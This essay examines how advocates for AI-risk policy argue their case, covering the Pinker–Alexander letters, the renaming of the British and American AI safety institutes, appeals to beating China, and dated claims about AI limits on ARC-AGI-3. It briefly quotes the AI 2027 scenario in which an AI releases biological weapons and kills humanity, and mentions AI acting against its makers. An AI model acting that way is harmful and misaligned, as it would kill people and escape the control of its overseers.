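Despite the insults, Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* The magazine Quillette estimates that this letter takes 52 minutes to read, compared with 8 for his September letter. Pinker took his first heading from Alexander's taunt "Really? Really?" and began by quoting the passage in *AI 2027* where an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones to kill the survivors. Alexander has put the chance that AI exterminates humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarked that this makes extermination likelier than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican nomination.

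Advocates who state their full view in vivid detail give opponents something to quote. But Pinker's use of this passage could mislead a hurried reader into thinking that Alexander and his co-authors expected everyone to die in 2027. Pinker observed that Alexander had given no date for extinction, and added that the group had considered 2027, then about six weeks away, the most likely year. They meant the most likely year for extremely capable AI to arrive, and the passage Pinker had just quoted puts the killing in mid-2030. The title of *AI 2027* makes this mistake easy, and they will have to keep correcting it.

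In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) has Rand complain that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and differ only about what kind of machine it is. This is a fair account of how much they share, but "regulate" can mean making companies liable for damage or signing a treaty to slow AI down. IT之家 reports that Alexander wants an international agreement to slow it down, which someone who doesn't expect a superintelligence has much less reason to want.

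Nobody polled the letters' readers, so we don't know which man persuaded more people. Experiments on science denial suggest that a hostile tone makes little difference to an audience, but they don't measure its effect on the person it targets. Pinker had opened with an apology and some concessions. An advocate who wanted him to sign a statement on oversight would have done better to accept them and write the statement.

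Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, was just as direct about the suspicion that warnings are a sales pitch. He called it clearly false, rather than arguing that companies should be held to their own words even if the warnings are marketing. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also pointed out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

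The survey is good evidence that companies didn't invent the worry, and the executives' early warnings are good evidence that they were sincere at the time. But neither rules out that a company sometimes uses a sincere warning to impress investors or win favourable rules, so "clearly false" goes a little too far.

### From safety to security

In November 2023 the British government set up an AI Safety Institute to study the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Ministers, rather than AI safety campaigners, chose the new word. Three days earlier the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

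In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change.

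For people who fear extinction, he was largely right. The institute went on studying whether people could lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. But people who wanted it to study biased software lost that subject as well as the old wording. Under the label "security", the institute kept some present harms on its agenda, those that criminals commit, but dropped one that companies and public bodies can commit by accident. The usual complaint, by contrast, is that talk of extinction pushes present harms off the agenda.

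The word "security" may still work against advocates because it suggests an attacker. It fits a terrorist who uses AI much better than an AI that acts against its own makers. An official who has thought only about attackers may fund excellent work on bioweapons and see no point in alignment. Eli Tyre worried about bioweapon briefings for the same reason. The institute has avoided this problem so far because its researchers already knew what they wanted to study, but a new minister who knew only its name might choose other topics.

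The United States changed its institute more sharply. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but it was also told to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. An institute that opponents of regulation can support may survive longer, and testing for bioweapons is useful whoever funds it. But the centre now also had to argue against foreign rules, some of which safety advocates might want.

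### Beating China

Many officials who are unmoved by warnings of extinction worry that China will overtake the United States. Some people who take AI risk seriously have therefore argued from that worry, and several of them share it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would determine which countries held power, that America and its allies had to build it first, and that a healthy lead would give them room to get safety right.

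Dario Amodei made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wanted democracies to slow China down for a few years by denying it advanced chips, and to spend some of that time building powerful AI more carefully. He sincerely believes both parts of this argument, but a listener can accept the first and reject the second. A listener whose aim is to beat China would see a two-year lead as something to extend, and every month spent on testing reduces it.

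OpenAI used the same premise to argue against state regulation. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, it cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that America's lead was narrowing, and asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Anyone who had told a senator that America must win the race would then have had to explain why the government shouldn't override laws that might slow American companies down.

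President Trump's AI plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" in its title, promised to cut regulation, which most advocates didn't want. It also promised to enforce chip export controls, test advanced models for national security risks and fund research on how AI systems work. Advocates who talked about China may have helped to get those last three measures included. They may also have made the race seem more urgent, but the administration had plenty of other reasons to think it was, and nobody knows how much the advocates contributed.

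An advocate can start from the same concern and reach a conclusion that doesn't encourage the race. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one built in California wouldn't serve American interests any better than one built in Beijing. A senator who cares only about national power can accept that argument, and it gives him a reason to want China to stop as well. But he has to believe that controlling a superintelligence is an unsolved problem, so the advocate still has to argue about AI itself, which the appeal to China was supposed to avoid.

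A senator who asks how America can win the "race" assumes that somebody can win it. An advocate could answer, "I'd like us to stay ahead of China, but I don't think anybody wins by building something they can't control." If the advocate doesn't care who is ahead, she should leave out the first half of that answer.

### Putting a date on what AI cannot do

Sceptics and advocates both make claims about what AI can't do. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (Aaronson, June 2022) describes an email discussion of GPT-3 among several scientists and writers. Pinker and the AI researcher Gary Marcus were among those more impressed by its blunders, while Alexander and Aaronson, a computer scientist, were more impressed by its abilities.

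In his letter to Pinker, Alexander recalls Marcus's finding that earlier models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker pointed to models that couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. An advocate could truthfully have agreed at the time that the models failed these tests, but if she had agreed that AI "can't reason about simple situations", she would have had to retract that fairly soon.

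These statements now go out of date in months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, by working out the rules and the goal of each one. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%. The foundation's page on Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 30.16% in July. Its September page, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports 62.7% for Astra on the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model.

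On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a different setup, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game. An advocate who says that AI went from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months is comparing two kinds of test, and a sceptic who knows this will trust her less. The fair comparison is between 0.5% and 62.7%, which is still a striking rise.

"AI systems can't solve puzzles that ordinary people can" was a reasonable concession in March but a bad one by September, whereas "In March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent" will always be true. The date also shows the listener that she expects the concession to become outdated, which gives him a more accurate idea of her view than a general remark about the limits of AI would.

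An "even if" argument can last longer than a sincere concession. "Even if AI never gets any better, badly tested systems already do harm" doesn't depend on how well models score. But if an advocate defends a testing rule only by saying that AI keeps making silly mistakes, a better model weakens her case. If she wants testing mainly because the systems are becoming more capable, she should say that too.

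A high score doesn't prove that the sceptics were wrong, either. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and a model that solves puzzle games may still be bad at running a shop. In their joint 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* group that AI would probably soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks but might still fail at ordinary tasks. ARC-AGI-3 came out after the essay, but they would have expected this kind of result from a benchmark, so an advocate who cites it against them isn't rebutting their view. It would count against a sceptic who said in March that no machine would manage these games for ten years, and the advocate could reasonably ask him what he now thinks AI won't be able to do by next March.
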